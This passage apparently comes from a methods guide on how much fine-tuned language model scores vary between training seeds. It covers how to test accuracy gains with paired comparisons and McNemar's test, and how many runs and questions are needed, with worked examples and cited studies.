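On BoolQ, accuracy hardly changed between runs, but two runs gave different answers to 5.2% of the questions, or about 170 out of 3,270. Both runs were right on 82.4% and both were wrong on 12.3%. Each run got about 15% wrong, so roughly four-fifths of its mistakes also appeared in the other run. Because mistakes can repeat in this way, if the company retrained its model and got "60 days" again, that would be only weak evidence that the answer is correct.

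To see where the last column comes from, suppose two runs disagree on a share D of the n questions, and that a change on one question has no bearing on changes elsewhere. The standard deviation of the score is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{D}{2n}}$$

For BoolQ this is √(0.0522/6,540), or 0.28 points, which is about what Zhou and colleagues observed. On the first three tasks, changing the seed changed which questions the model got right but probably produced equally good models. On WiC and COPA, the scores varied far more than independent changes can explain, so some runs produced better models than others.

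One bad run can cause most of a large spread in results. On MultiRC, another of the tasks, recall (the share of correct options that the model accepted) averaged 68% with a standard deviation of 38 points. Four runs near 85% and one at 0% would give these figures, so one model had probably learned to reject every option.

Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an early language model, 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task and used the same reasoning to separate real differences from luck. The standard deviation of the test-set scores was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger one. Without the part due to independent changes, the estimated standard deviations were 0.21 and 2.08. For the smaller model, the 15% of runs with the best validation scores were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set, so training many models and keeping the best one would have gained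 almost nothing. It could have helped for the larger model.

### Equal accuracy with different answers

Further training can also change a model's individual answers while leaving its accuracy nearly the same. In Amatya and colleagues' test, the RL stage of FactGRPO, which follows an SFT stage, lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA's 817 questions by only half a point, but it turned 38 wrong answers right and 42 right answers wrong.

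An employee who asks one of the 42 questions is worse off than before. A developer who compares only the two averages would conclude that the RL stage did almost nothing, even though it changed whether the answer was right on a tenth of the questions. These changes don't show that the factual reward taught the model anything, because each method had only one training run and another seed might have changed many of the same answers.

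Runs with similar scores on the usual test can also differ more on unfamiliar material. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) found large variability of this kind among 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT. Jordan trained 1,000 image classifiers and estimated the real standard deviation between them at 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on sketches. If the company's test questions all follow the handbook's wording, two training runs may perform more alike on the test than on questions employees word themselves.

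### When the spread is larger than the effect

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, describe what can happen when developers measure this variation late. They were fine-tuning Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to reason in Greek, and accuracy wasn't improving. For several weeks they blamed the training data and built five more collections of it. Then they retrained one configuration with nothing changed but the seed:

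| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The scores ranged over 7.7 points, more than any effect of data or training procedure they had measured. They estimated the error from the choice of 1,000 questions at ±3.4 points and the variation between training runs at about twice that, but they seem to have compared the full range of scores with half the width of an interval. If ±3.4 is a 95% interval, its standard error is 1.7 points, so the standard deviation between runs, 4.4 points, is about two and a half times as large.

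With only three runs, both ratios are very uncertain. Two of the scores are almost identical, and the third run looks like an occasional failure rather than ordinary variation. Formatting may also explain some of its drop, since it often left out the line that the grader reads first. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Even so, the result overturned five conclusions they had already written down. The only accuracy effect that survived was a 6.9-point difference between training procedures, found by comparing 15 separately trained models.

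Other properties varied less. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning was 132 to 152 words long. A training procedure can therefore produce some properties reliably even when accuracy varies between runs.

Safety scores can also vary between runs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on ordinary instructions, after removing safety-related questions. They gave each model a harmfulness score, the share of 440 unsafe requests it fulfilled. In the most extreme case, five copies of Llama-3.2-1B trained for four epochs with different seeds scored from 0.73 to 0.82, a difference of about 40 requests.

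Some of this variation comes from sampling the answers at a temperature of 0.7, rather than from the seed. But sampling alone would have produced a standard deviation of at most 2 points, and five scores would typically have spanned less than 5 points. Fine-tuning clearly raised harmfulness compared with the starting model in every case, so a single run would have shown the right direction but not the precise size of the effect.

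Many fine-tuning procedures are more stable. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.8 points for one set of Qwen3 runs, but warns that three runs per setting can't establish statistical significance. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), three runs of ordinary SFT scored 52.0% to 52.2% on TriviaQA, and four runs of a more elaborate procedure scored 66.5% to 69.9%. The 15-point gap between the two procedures is too large to be plausibly explained by the choice of seed. But a single run of the second procedure could have overstated its average by as much as 2.4 points.

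### A comparison on 1,000 questions

Suppose the company's starting model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and its fine-tuned model gets 820. One way to judge the gain of two points is to treat the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. For accuracies p_A and p_B, Miller's unpaired standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n}+\frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times0.20}{1000}+\frac{0.82\times0.18}{1000}}=0.0175$$

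The 95% interval is the gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or −1.4 to +5.4 points. The interval includes negative values, so by this calculation the fine-tuned model could be the worse of the two.

Both models answered the same questions, however, so the company can compare them question by question:

| | Fine-tuned model right | Fine-tuned model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model right | 760 | 40 |
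| Starting model wrong | 60 | 140 |

The 900 questions on which nothing changed don't help to decide which model is better. A paired analysis gives each gained answer a value of 1, each lost answer −1 and the rest 0. The standard error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06+0.04-0.02^2}{1000}}=0.0100$$

The interval narrows to between 0.04 and 3.96 points, which just excludes zero. With 30 answers gained and 10 lost, the gain would still be two points, but the standard error would be 0.63 and the evidence much stronger. The company can't work out how many answers were gained and lost from the two averages, so it has to keep the individual results.

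McNemar's exact test calculates the probability that 100 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 60 to 40. That probability is 5.7%, slightly above the usual 5% limit, while the normal approximation behind the interval gives 4.6%. The gain is borderline by either method. The exact test is safer on smaller question sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the normal approximation is unreliable below a few hundred questions.

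So far, the calculation concerns these two particular models. If the company wants to know whether its fine-tuning procedure improves accuracy, it also has to allow for the training run. Let σ_run be one point. The starting model is fixed, so this uncertainty enters only once:

$$\sqrt{1.0^2+1.0^2}=1.41\text{ points}$$

The interval is now −0.8 to +4.8. The data that gave borderline evidence for this fine-tuned model give only weak evidence for the procedure.

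### How many runs and questions would settle it

Suppose the true gain is two points and the company wants a 90% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. The standard error can then be at most 2/(1.96 + 1.28), or 0.62 points. If a tenth of the answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, as above, the company needs about 2,600 questions to test only the model it already has.

To test the procedure, it needs more runs as well. With σ_run at one point, these combinations would be enough:

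| Fine-tuned models | Questions |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | No number is enough |
| 3 | About 21,000 |
| 4 | About 7,700 |
| 6 | About 4,700 |
| 10 | About 3,600 |

Six runs and 4,700 questions is probably the most economical choice, unless training is very cheap. But these figures apply only if the company already knows σ_run. If it has to estimate σ_run from the same runs, it needs about five runs even with unlimited questions. Three runs give a very poor estimate, since a measured standard deviation of one point is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.5 to 6.3 points.

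Comparing two fine-tuning procedures takes more runs, because both sides vary. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give the number needed for each procedure, before allowing for the choice of questions, as

$$2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma_{\text{run}}}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where Δ is the difference to detect. With a standard deviation of one point and a difference of two, this comes to six runs each. With their own standard deviation of 4.4, they would have needed about 11 runs each to confirm an effect of 6.3 points and about 40 for one of 3.2, which they couldn't afford.

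Larger gains are far easier to detect. If σ_run is one point and a tenth of the answers change, one run and 400 questions would be enough to detect a gain of six points. A company with a short handbook may be unable to write thousands of separate questions about it, so it might reasonably act only on large gains.

These calculations also assume that scores from repeated runs follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, which is not true when some runs collapse. If one run in ten fails badly, there is a 73% chance that none of three runs will fail, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Developers should therefore report every run's score as well as the average.

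### When retraining costs too much

A company that can afford only one fine-tuned model can still use the paired test to check whether that model does better than the one it would replace. This is the company's most pressing question, because it will deploy that particular model. However, the company can't claim that the fine-tuning procedure causes the gain or that the next run will repeat it.

The company can also calculate how much variation between runs it would take to explain the result. If the gain is six points and the paired standard error is one, the gain remains statistically significant as long as σ_run is below about 2.9 points. A gain of two points becomes insignificant with almost any variation between runs. The company could take a plausible σ_run from published studies or from repeated runs of a smaller model, but the spreads above range from about 0.1 to more than 12 points,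 so such an estimate is only a rough guess.

Even one extra run is useful, because two very different scores would show that small gains mean little. If the company trains several models and keeps the best, it should test that model again on new questions, since part of its lead is probably luck. When the company fine-tunes again after a handbook change, the earlier test results no longer apply to the model it is using.
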